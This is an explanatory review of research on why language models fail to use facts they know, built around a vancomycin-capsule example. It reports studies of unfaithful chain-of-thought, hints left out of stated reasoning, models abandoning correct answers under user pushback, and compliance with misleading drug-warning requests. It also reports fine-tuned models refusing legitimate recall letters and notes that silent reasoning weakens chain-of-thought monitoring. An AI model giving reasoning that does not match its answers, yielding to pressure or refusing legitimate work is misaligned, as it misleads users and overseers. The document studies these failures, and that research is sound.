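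To find out what a hidden representation contained, the researchers copied it into a different prompt, a technique called Patchscopes. The second prompt gave a few names with short descriptions ("Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ended with a placeholder. The researchers replaced the placeholder's representation with the one for "Imagine" and let the model continue. If the model wrote about John Lennon, the copied representation contained information about him.

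When a model could recall both facts but still answered the question incorrectly, the researchers could read the bridge entity from its hidden representation in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, the first step had succeeded, so the failure must have come later.

Biran and colleagues suspected that the network sometimes finished the first step too late to carry out the second. They tested this with a method they call back-patching. They recorded a hidden representation at one layer, then ran the same prompt again, inserted the recording at an earlier layer and let the network continue from there. A result that had emerged late could then pass through the earlier layers, which might contain the second fact.

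| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity first readable, right answers | Bridge entity first readable, wrong answers | Wrong answers that back-patching could correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 8.9 | Layer 9.1 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Layer 7.7 | Layer 7.4 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | Layer 8.9 | Layer 11.9 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | Layer 27.1 | Layer 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | Layer 5.4 | Layer 4.9 | 66% |
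| Pythia 12B | 36 | Layer 5.0 | Layer 6.3 | 63% |

The layer numbers are averages. The researchers back-patched either the end of the first hop ("Imagine") or the end of the whole prompt ("is"), and the last column gives whichever worked more often.

In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared three layers later when the model got the question wrong than when it got it right, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier. Late recall of the bridge entity may therefore explain many failures in some models and few in others.

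The back-patching results are stronger evidence because they come from changing the computation, not only observing it. Moving a representation gives the model no new facts, yet it often led to the right answer. But the criterion for success was lenient. A question counted as correctable if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer network has 496 possible pairs, so some successes may have been luck. Using the method in practice would also require knowing which pair to choose. Biran and colleagues thought written reasoning would be far more effective for answering questions correctly.

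*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews later research that found the same disconnect, in which networks often retrieve the bridge entity correctly but their higher layers don't use it. The failure rate also varies between subjects and settings, so we can't use a gap measured on questions about singers to estimate the gap for drugs.

### Facts from separate documents

A model may learn how the gut handles vancomycin from one document and how to treat skin infections from another. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tests whether models can connect facts they have never seen together. It uses invented facts about people and things nobody had written about, so the models could not rely on text that already connected them.

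The researchers fine-tuned models on linked pairs of these facts, which means they trained existing models further on a small set of examples. For some pairs, the training examples included the two single questions and the two-step question, to teach the models to combine facts. For the rest, the training examples included only the single questions, and the researchers kept the two-step questions for the test.

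All the models did well on the single questions. They also did well on the two-step questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they couldn't, they scored no better than chance on the two-step questions.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans called this failure the two-hop curse. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) traces it to the fine-tuning, not to a general inability of networks to silently combine facts from different sources. Fine-tuning on a fact such as "A's spouse is B" teaches a model to produce B as an answer, but the second hop requires B in another form, as something to look up. In the paper's experiments, when new facts were stored in the form that the second hop uses, the models combined them more often than they combined facts they already had.

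The chance-level scores therefore may not apply to facts about vancomycin, which a model would have read about many times in ordinary training. But the comparison also implies that models often fail to combine facts learned that way.

### Unwritten reasoning in newer models

Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it out. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that unwritten reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls, and that some changes to the network's design also improve it.

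Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a log perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to below about 2.2. OpenAI measured it on its own code, so the figures don't directly show how well the models predict medical writing.

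*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. In it, draganover asks all the leading developers to publish their models' time horizons for unwritten reasoning, as OpenAI has done. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person.

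A time horizon can't be converted into a number of facts. A task might take someone ten minutes because it involves long arithmetic or because it depends on three obscure facts. To find out how many drug facts a model can chain silently, researchers would have to give it questions with two, three and four steps, and count only those for which it knew every fact. The number would probably be lower than the success rate on one step suggests. If a model made each hidden connection 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete a chain of three only 73% of the time.

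Changes to the network's design could matter more than perplexity for the timing problem. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets a model compute for longer before writing each token of its reasoning. According to a press report that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes information through the same layers several times.

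Looping would routinely do what researchers do by hand in back-patching. If the network finished the first step in a late layer, the result could go through the early layers again on the next pass, and the network could look up the second fact there. If the report is right, GPT-6 Astra should miss fewer two-step connections than the models that Biran and colleagues tested, at least when the cause is that the first step finishes too late.

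A model that works out that capsules would fail, without writing out the steps, gives better advice but leaves less reasoning for anyone checking that advice to inspect. Wang and colleagues expect that as models become more intelligent, it will become harder to monitor them through their written reasoning.

### The unwritten fact about absorption

The timing problem doesn't explain why the model fails to use the note about injection that it wrote in its vancomycin reply, because the network can process a written note from the first layer.

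A model may not use a fact even when it is in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, studied arguments such as "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal", therefore "Socrates is mortal". Language models could combine two such premises in a prompt, but they tended to guess at random when the prompt also contained distracting premises.

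The researchers then trained a small three-layer network on artificial problems of this kind. It guessed for a long time before its accuracy jumped to 100%, so training can teach a network to ignore the distractions. A long medical record, with many diagnoses and prescriptions, could distract a model in a similar way. This is less likely to explain the vancomycin reply, because the user's question is short and mentions only one illness.

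Hidden recall better explains what the reply leaves out. To reject the capsules without writing anything more, the network would have to recall from "vancomycin" that the gut barely absorbs the drug, then conclude that a swallowed dose won't reach the leg. Poor absorption is the intermediate fact here, as John Lennon is in the question about *Imagine*. If the network retrieved that fact too late, "capsules" could still be the most likely next word, even though the model would correctly answer a direct question about absorption.

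Trivia questions are an imperfect comparison because they specify both lookups, as in "the spouse of the performer of Imagine." A patient who asks which antibiotic to take doesn't mention absorption, so the model may never look it up. Similarly, most of Gick and Holyoak's students didn't use the story about the general without a hint. The compositionality gap doesn't count such failures, because every two-step question specifies what to look up. A model with a small gap could still overlook absorption when it chooses a treatment.

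A model could also get the vancomycin case right by a shortcut. If it had learned the label's statement that the capsules don't work for other types of infection, it could reject them without using the fact that the gut absorbs little vancomycin. The patient would get good advice, but the same model might fail with a drug that people write about less. Tests that use only familiar drugs could therefore overstate how well models combine facts.

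### A prediction

If the model fails because it doesn't retrieve the fact about absorption in time, writing that fact into the reply just before the recommendation should reduce the probability of recommending capsules, *p*, to nearly zero. The effect would probably be smaller if the model had settled on capsules before its written reasoning began. The added sentence should state only that the gut absorbs very little vancomycin, because if it also stated that capsules would fail, the model could copy that conclusion without making the inference.

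If supplying the fact corrects the model's answer, the model may simply never have learned it. The test therefore needs a model that correctly answers the direct question about absorption in a separate conversation. Mohan and Karaletsos found an improvement when they supplied drug mechanisms, which fits the prediction, but some of that improvement could be due to the model not knowing the mechanisms.

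The added sentence also indicates that absorption matters. It would help equally whether the model had retrieved the fact too late or not at all. With an open model, researchers could try to distinguish these cases by searching the hidden representations for the fact about absorption, as Biran and colleagues did for bridge entities. If they found it only in the later layers, the model probably retrieved it too late. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence that the model never retrieved it, because Patchscopes failed to detect the bridge entity in 25% to 54% of the questions the models answered correctly.

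## Answers that do not follow from the written reasoning

Adding the fact about absorption to the vancomycin reply can correct the recommendation only if the recommendation depends on what the model writes. The answer may already be fixed before the model starts to write. A familiar association can also outweigh a fact in the text, and a user's request can push the model towards an answer that its own reasoning counts against.

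### Answers settled in advance

A pre-committed answer is one that researchers can predict from a model's internal state before the model writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such answers in five small open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. The models answered two-choice questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, an action is socially acceptable, a sentence about sport is plausible, or a conclusion fits some premises.

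Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the hidden representation of the colon. They averaged the representations for the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

**w** = **μ**(yes) − **μ**(no)

The result, **w**, is a direction in the model's internal space. To predict the answer to a new question, the researchers measured how closely the question's representation pointed along **w**. This kind of test is called a linear probe. They scored it by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

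They also tested whether the models' answers depended on their written reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct replies and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In a separate test, they had GPT-5 edit the reasoning slightly so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUC of the probe | Answers changed when the reasoning was removed | Answers changed when it implied the opposite |
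|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Supplying opposite reasoning usually changed more answers. These models therefore usually gave their pre-committed answer if nothing contradicted it, but often dropped it when the text supported a different one. So the proposed sentence about absorption might change a model's answer even if the model had already chosen capsules.

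The removal results are weaker evidence than they look. The questions had only two answers, so a model that could only guess without its reasoning would still repeat its original answer about half the time. If 20% of answers changed, about 40% may have depended on the reasoning. The highest rate, 52% for Gemma 2 9B on sport, is about what guessing would produce. A model might also work out its answer after the ellipsis instead of before the reasoning. This could explain why few answers changed on logical deduction even though the probe predicted the answers poorly.

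Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction **w** affects the answer by adding a multiple of it to the model's hidden representations as the model wrote, a technique called steering. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one case, a model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi. When the researchers steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and accepted the sentence.

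Other steered replies stated the facts correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. This resembles the vancomycin reply, but the researchers caused these errors by steering, so the experiment doesn't show how often they happen without it. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have partly changed the answer directly rather than through an earlier decision.

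### Larger models and harder questions

For some questions, the answers of much larger models can also be predicted from the start. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. They used a more complex probe that combined information from all the tokens so far. They also used another model to check, as the reasoning grew, whether the text so far had reached an answer.

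On general-knowledge questions, the probe could usually predict the final answer at the beginning, well before the reader could tell from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader both started near chance and improved together, which suggests the models were working out the answer as they wrote.

In 215 of 522 general-knowledge replies from DeepSeek-R1 (41%), the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in its answer didn't change. Among DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained to imitate it, the larger models' answers to general-knowledge questions were more predictable at the start.

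Settling on an answer early is often harmless. On the general-knowledge questions, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of its accuracy and cut the text by 68%. But the early answer can be wrong, and the reasoning may not correct it. Naming the antibiotics that work against MRSA is mostly recall, so a model might settle on vancomycin immediately. None of these studies tested whether it would settle on giving it as capsules just as early.

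Evidence is mixed on how well steering works on models trained to reason at length. Cox and colleagues found that steering had almost no effect on the answers of GPT-OSS 20B. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a different decision, whether a reasoning model calls an outside tool. They could sometimes read this decision before the first word of reasoning. Steering reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

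A probe can succeed even when the model has not made a decision, because just before a model writes a word, its hidden representation has to contain what it needs to produce that word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several possible answers. They probed the small model Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. The probes identified the name it was about to write 96.6% of the time, but its final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

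Han and colleagues used a different model, different questions and a different probe, and found the reverse, that the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out early decisions. But it isn't surprising that a probe can detect "capsules" one word before the model writes it. The probe used by Cox and colleagues is less open to this objection because it reads the model before the reasoning begins.

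The closest medical test used only the models' inputs and outputs. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each step in a model's reasoning, they blanked out the matching part of the question and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

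The paper interprets this as a sign that the answers often did not depend on the stated steps. However, several symptoms in an examination question may point to the same diagnosis, so a model could use all of them and still reach the same answer when one is removed. Because the researchers removed information from the question, the test is also better evidence of which facts the models needed than of whether they needed to write their reasoning.

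### Different arguments for the same answer

Researchers can also ask a question in two opposite ways to find answers that don't follow from the written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those attempts, its stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

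The researchers repeated this with 4,834 pairs of questions and 15 models, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair only if the model was much more accurate on one version than on the other and its errors matched its general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. The share of pairs counted ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o mini. These models are now old, and most of those that reasoned at length had low rates.

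One explanation is that the model leans towards an answer and then writes an argument for it. Another is that the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls, and the model bases its answer on those facts. The second explanation can't account for the cases in which the model used the same facts both times but argued from them differently. Among models with enough inconsistent pairs to analyse, these cases made up a median of 18% of those pairs. In most of the others, the model changed its facts, for example by giving a film two different release dates.

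### A cough that began before the drug

Some associations are so common in medical writing that they can outweigh the details of a case. Enalapril, a blood pressure drug, is an ACE inhibitor, a class well known for causing a dry cough. *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) reports a test by internal medicine physician Peter Farag in which this association leads to the wrong answer.

Farag's prompt describes a woman with asthma and recent weight gain who started coughing two months ago. She then sees her doctor for a regular check-up and forgets to mention the cough. The doctor finds high blood pressure and prescribes enalapril. Farag instructs the model to determine what triggered the cough and to ask for clarification until it is confident. Enalapril can't be the trigger, because she was already coughing before she was prescribed it.

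In September 2025, Farag tried eight models. All attributed the woman's cough to enalapril, and none asked for clarification. Some advised stopping the drug, which could leave her blood pressure untreated without curing the cough. In March 2026, he gave the same prompt to 13 models, including newer versions of several of the first eight. Eleven failed every time, among them ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro was always right, and Grok 4.20 was right some of the time.

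In the most relevant failure, from the earlier test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that "the cough began before she ever took the first dose" but still attributed the cough to enalapril. This comes close to a missing link between the stated fact and the answer. Confirming it would require testing whether the model attributes the cough to enalapril just as often when the cough starts after the first dose.

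Farag ran Grok 4.20 on the case 40 times, with several copies of the model debating it in each run. According to Polevikov, Grok succeeded when one of the copies checked the order of events. The reported success rate was 0% for debates under 25 seconds and 97.5% for debates over 33 seconds. Farag interprets this as Grok needing the extra time to reach the timeline check. The debates may also have lasted longer because a copy had already identified the timeline issue, which gave the others something to debate.

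This was one physician's informal test with one invented patient, so it can't show how often models make such errors. Farag's diagnosis of silent reflux, in which stomach contents irritate the throat without causing heartburn, is also debatable. The prompt doesn't contain enough information to establish it, and asthma can cause a cough too. But blaming enalapril is a mistake even if the cause isn't reflux.

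### How an association outweighs a fact

A larger experiment shows how a fact can affect a model's answer without governing it. If someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 100 metres away, they should drive, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, put versions of this question to seven open models and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They calculated a score for each:

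*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. For comparison, the researchers asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is nearby.

The scores for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as those for the coffee shop, but were lower by a roughly constant amount. The need for the car shifted every model towards driving, but in six of the seven the shift was too small to overcome the strong preference for walking short distances. Those six switched to driving at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. If the need for the car had determined the answer, the score would have been negative at every distance.

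The seventh model, GPT-OSS 120B, got the right answer in a similar way, because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only 0.9, and adding the average shift of −2.5 for the car wash gives about −1.6, which favours driving.

The cough test may work similarly, with the link between ACE inhibitors and coughing favoring one answer and the order of events favoring another. The timeline might make every model slightly less likely to blame enalapril, but change the answer only in models where that link is weak. A model that gives the timeline so little weight would fall between using the fact properly and ignoring it.

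The comparison isn't exact, because the cough prompt includes the order of events, but the car-wash question leaves out the fact that the car must be there. Models averaged 40% on similar puzzles with unstated physical constraints in *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers.

A correct answer to one version of a question can also be misleading. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit reverses the best choice, for example by changing a couch that is too heavy to carry into a lamp. They tested ten models, including these three:

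| | Took account of the constraint when it applied | Acted as if it applied when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

All ten models made the second kind of error more often than they missed a real constraint. A score based only on questions where the constraint applies would not have shown this. Farag's test has the same limitation, because a model that always doubted drug side effects would have passed it. A second prompt, in which the cough begins after the patient starts taking enalapril, would identify such a model.

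### Pressure from the request

A user's request can also conflict with facts a model can state. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write a letter warning people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and telling them to take the generic version instead. The two names referred to the same drug, as with Tylenol and acetaminophen. The researchers had previously found that the models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly.

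Most of the models wrote the letters anyway. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, Llama 3 8B with 47 (94%) and Llama 3 70B with 29 (58%). These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates don't describe current systems.

The request is not quite as illogical as the paper suggests, because a brand-name drug and its generic version can contain different inactive ingredients, and one of those could cause a side effect. But the models had no evidence of such a problem, and a patient who believed the letter could conclude that the brand-name drug was dangerous and that the same drug under another name was safe.

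The researchers tried two additions to the prompt. The first was a statement that the model could refuse, which raised refusals from 0 to 32 out of 50 for GPT-4 and from 0 to 31 for GPT-4o, but had little effect on the Llama models. The second was an instruction to recall how the brand and generic names matched before responding. With both additions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 requests (94%) and correctly explained why. Llama 3 70B refused 46, and GPT-4o mini refused 31.

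The effect of permission suggests that the two GPT models had often complied because the prompt asked them to. But adding the reminder made a further difference, so this was probably not the only cause. The reminder may have helped the models bring up a fact they would otherwise not have used, although it could also have signalled that something was wrong with the names. With the combined prompt, Llama 3 8B instead gave 33 refusals that didn't explain the problem, up from one. The prompt may have cued it to refuse without leading it to connect the refusal to the drugs.

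Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of such requests, each paired with a refusal that explained the error. They then tested the models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the examples. Refusals rose from 12% to 100% for GPT-4o mini and from 30% to 99% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o mini refused and gave the correct reason in 79% of all cases, and Llama 3 8B did so in 70%. The models had learned more than a list of drugs, because they also refused more often when the researchers replaced the drugs with singers, writers or places that have two names.

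The training made the models refuse some reasonable requests. On 20 such requests, including letters about real drug recalls, the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. The paper describes this as a good balance because the models explained their refusals and did about as well as before on general tests. But refusing a quarter or more of legitimate requests would be a serious problem in a clinic, especially when the request is to warn patients about a recall. With only 20 requests, the true refusal rate is uncertain.

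### When the user pushes back

Users can also pressure a model after it has answered correctly. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without new evidence. One question was about where tonsil tissue is found. After being asked "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B worked through the options again and concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, which was correct, but then told the user that it was D.

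When Qwen3-32B first changed a correct answer to a wrong one in its separate reasoning mode, its reasoning still supported the correct answer in about half of cases on two sets of multiple-choice questions. With the mode off, the figure was 13% to 15%. But turning the mode off would not have protected users, because the model changed its answer more often without it. On one set of questions, it did so 30% of the time, compared with 12% with the mode on.

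In 84% of the cases where correct reasoning preceded a wrong answer, the model gave the correct letter the highest probability immediately after the reasoning. In these cases, it seems to have switched to the wrong answer while writing its reply to the user. If it had settled on the wrong answer in advance, we would expect the wrong letter to have had the highest probability at that point.

When Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to their medical questions that simply stated that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned it in about half of its responses. A doctor could not tell from most of these explanations that the hint had affected the answer.

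### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different result if someone changes the prompt or the reasoning and runs the model again. For a model that writes the note about injection and recommends vancomycin capsules, the predictions are:

| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The model settled on capsules in advance | Remove the written reasoning | It recommends capsules about as often |
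| Capsules are a familiar choice | Use a drug with the same absorption problem that people rarely associate with capsules | It recommends capsules less often |
| The request favours capsules | Ask the same question in neutral words | It recommends capsules less often |
| The model did not combine the facts | State that the gut barely absorbs vancomycin | It almost stops recommending capsules |

Researchers testing how pressure affects a model's answers also need to know that the model gets the question right without pressure. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), an experiment on agreement with users' wrong suggestions, first asked each question ten times in a neutral setting and kept only those the model answered correctly more than half the time.

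The predictions overlap because the causes can work together. A familiar association may lead a model to settle on capsules early, and the tests for both causes would then come out positive. Stating the fact about absorption could also correct an answer the model had already settled on, since opposite reasoning often changed the small models' answers. Pressure is a less likely cause in the vancomycin example because the user asked a neutral question. It would be more plausible if the user had asked for something to take at home.

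A single transcript is seldom enough to choose between these explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply about the cough fits all of them. The model may have settled on enalapril as soon as it read the prompt and written the timeline without using it. It may have taken the timeline into account but given more weight to the link between ACE inhibitors and coughing. Or the instruction to identify a trigger confidently may have led it to name the only drug in the story. Rerunning the prompt with the cough starting after the first dose would show whether the timeline mattered. Allowing the model to answer that the cause is unknown would show whether the instruction mattered.

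## Finding where the reasoning broke in a single answer

One bad reply can fit several explanations. Someone who can rerun the same model can rule some of them out by changing one thing at a time and counting how often the recommendation changes.

### Six tests for the vancomycin reply

The tests start from the reply that mentions injection and then recommends capsules for an infected leg.

1. Ask the original question many times, each time in a new conversation. This gives an estimate of *p*, the probability of recommending capsules.
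2. Ask for the fact alone: how much of a swallowed dose of vancomycin reaches the bloodstream?
3. Ask for the bridging inference alone: would swallowed vancomycin treat a skin infection?
4. Copy the original reply up to the end of the note about injection, add "The gut barely absorbs vancomycin, so capsules would not treat this leg", and have the model finish the reply.
5. Copy the same text, but change the note to its opposite, that doctors mainly give vancomycin by mouth for these infections. Have the model finish the reply.
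6. Delete the note and have the model finish the reply.

Tests 4 to 6 also need a baseline in which the model finishes the unedited text. That text comes from a reply that went wrong, so it may make the model more likely to recommend capsules than the question alone would.

Suppose someone runs each test 50 times. These results are invented:

| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| 1. Original question | Capsules in 30 of 50 replies |
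| 2. Fact alone | Right in 49 of 50 |
| 3. Bridging inference alone | Right in 47 of 50 |
| Baseline: unedited text | Capsules in 32 of 50 |
| 4. Bridging inference added | Capsules in 1 of 50 |
| 5. Note reversed | Capsules in 36 of 50 |
| 6. Note deleted | Capsules in 33 of 50 |

This model can state that the gut barely absorbs vancomycin, can infer what that means for a skin infection, and acts on that inference when it is in the text. Without it, the model still recommends capsules more often than not. This failure is a lapse, because the model could make the bridging inference but didn't use it.

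The rate of capsules was 64% with the original note and 72% with the reversed one, but this difference could easily be chance. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* runs, the standard error of the difference is √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*]. With *n* = 50, it is about 9 percentage points, more than the 8-point difference. Fifty runs are enough to detect the large effect of test 4, but not to tell a small effect from none.

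Other patterns of results would point to other diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Fact alone | Inference alone | Inference added | Note reversed or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Wrong | Wrong | Capsules nearly stop | Little change |
| Missing bridge | Right | Wrong | Capsules nearly stop | Little change |
| Bridge available but unused | Right | Right | Capsules nearly stop | Little change |
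| Fact outweighed | Right | Right | Capsules become less common | Capsules become more common |
| Answer fixed in advance | Right | Right | Little change | Little change |

The sentence in test 4 nearly states the answer, so it should help a model that lacks the fact, lacks the bridge or has both. Adding only the fact about absorption should help a model that lacked it, but not one that fails to infer what the fact implies.

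The hardest diagnosis to confirm is that the model fixed its answer in advance, because opposing text can overturn such an answer, as it often did in the small models that Cox and colleagues tested. The model would then look the same as one with an unused bridge. Checking whether it chooses capsules as often without written reasoning would help distinguish the two cases.

Many commercial products don't let users write the beginning of the model's reply. Users can put the added sentence in their question instead, but the model may then agree with it because the user said it.

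### Edited reasoning in research

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment on six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These models write a long draft of their reasoning and then a separate answer. The researchers inserted an error into a model's draft for a multiple-choice question and let the model continue. In one version, the inserted step restated the options with their letters shifted, so option A became B and so on. In another, it garbled the option the model was going to choose.

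Another language model then judged whether the draft corrected the error or followed it. A model passed if it corrected the error and kept its original conclusion, or followed the error and changed its conclusion to match. The six models passed 46% to 58% of the time on graduate-level science questions and 49% to 68% on general factual questions.

Models usually responded more to an inserted error when it was worded as a second thought than when it was worded as ordinary progress. On the science questions, QwQ-32B passed 69% of the time when shifted letters were presented as a second thought and 40% when they weren't. A test that reverses the note about injection should therefore use several wordings, because a model may not respond to a flat statement.

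A model can fail this test without reasoning badly. The correct options were still in the question, so a model could sensibly ignore a garbled copy of them without saying so. Similarly, a model that has learned how doctors give vancomycin might silently ignore a false note. If reversing the note changes nothing, the note may have had no influence, or the model may have relied on what it already knew.

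In a separate test, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of the draft and checked whether the final answer followed it. Depending on the model, the answer agreed with the new conclusion an average of 20% to 46% of the time on the science questions and 13% to 82% of the time on the factual questions. Rejecting a false conclusion can make an answer more accurate, as the researchers acknowledge. But it also means that someone who reads only the draft may be wrong about what the model will tell the user.

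Models can also depart from their reasoning when nobody has edited it. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, gave seven models potentially harmful requests. In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and the set of requests, either the written reasoning or the final response was harmful, but not both.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking the model why it recommended capsules would be quicker but would provide only weak evidence. The model generates its explanation as new text, which may not describe the computation behind the recommendation.

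Even the reasons that a model writes before answering are often incomplete. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's only 39%. Reasoning that omits a hint is not necessarily invented. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them.

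Explanations written after the answer may be worse, because the model can fit them to the answer it has already given. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam that such explanations offer "false hope" in health care because they don't reliably show when a model is wrong.

A follow-up question can also supply the link it is meant to test. For example, a user might ask, "Why capsules, if doctors usually inject vancomycin?" This puts the drug's usual form next to the recommendation and implies that they conflict. If the model then replies that capsules would not work, the reply shows that it can make the inference with help, like the students who solved the tumour puzzle after a hint, but not that it made the inference when it chose the capsules.

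The model may also retract its advice only because the user seems unhappy with it. The user can check for this by asking the same follow-up question about a correct recommendation, such as capsules for MRSA in the bowel. If the model retracts that advice too, it is responding to the challenge, and its retraction of the leg infection advice is weak evidence about which facts it has learned.

Neutral follow-up questions also have a drawback. They give the model more room to reason, which can change its answer. Xiong and colleagues compared the answers models gave immediately after an edited draft with those they gave after first writing an explanation. On the science questions, the two answers differed 29% to 33% of the time for four of the six models, 51% for the smallest model and 16% for QwQ-32B.

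In one example, the edited draft ended with B (39%) as the answer to a question about Tunisia. QwQ-32B chose B when it had to answer immediately, but A (24%) when it explained itself first. Likewise, the model could have worked out a good explanation of why capsules would fail only when the user asked.

### Drawing the argument as a graph

A graph of the vancomycin reply shows the problem as a note with no edge leading from it. Software could look for such notes in many replies. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, had GPT-5.4 draw graphs of 750 diagnostic explanations that five models, including GPT-5.4 itself, wrote for 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The nodes included symptoms, test results and possible diagnoses, and the edges recorded relationships such as a finding supporting a diagnosis or counting against it.

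Patel, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, checked 30 graphs against the original explanations. Patel found that 98.4% of the 1,783 edges were correct and that the graphs captured about 95% of the relationships stated in the explanations. This suggests that a language model can list the stated inferences in a medical argument fairly accurately, although only Patel checked the graphs.

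However, the method as designed would hide a missing link. The instructions to GPT-5.4 required every node to have at least one edge and prohibited edges for relationships that the explanation didn't state. If an explanation mentioned injection but didn't connect it to anything, GPT-5.4 would have to leave that fact out or invent a connection. Anyone using the method to find unused facts would need to allow nodes without edges, while still prohibiting edges for unstated relationships.

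Patel also measured how similar the graphs were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity between two models' graphs was 0.488 when both diagnosed the same case correctly and 0.484 when both were wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. Patel concludes that accuracy and the structure of the reasoning are different things, so testing one can't replace testing the other.

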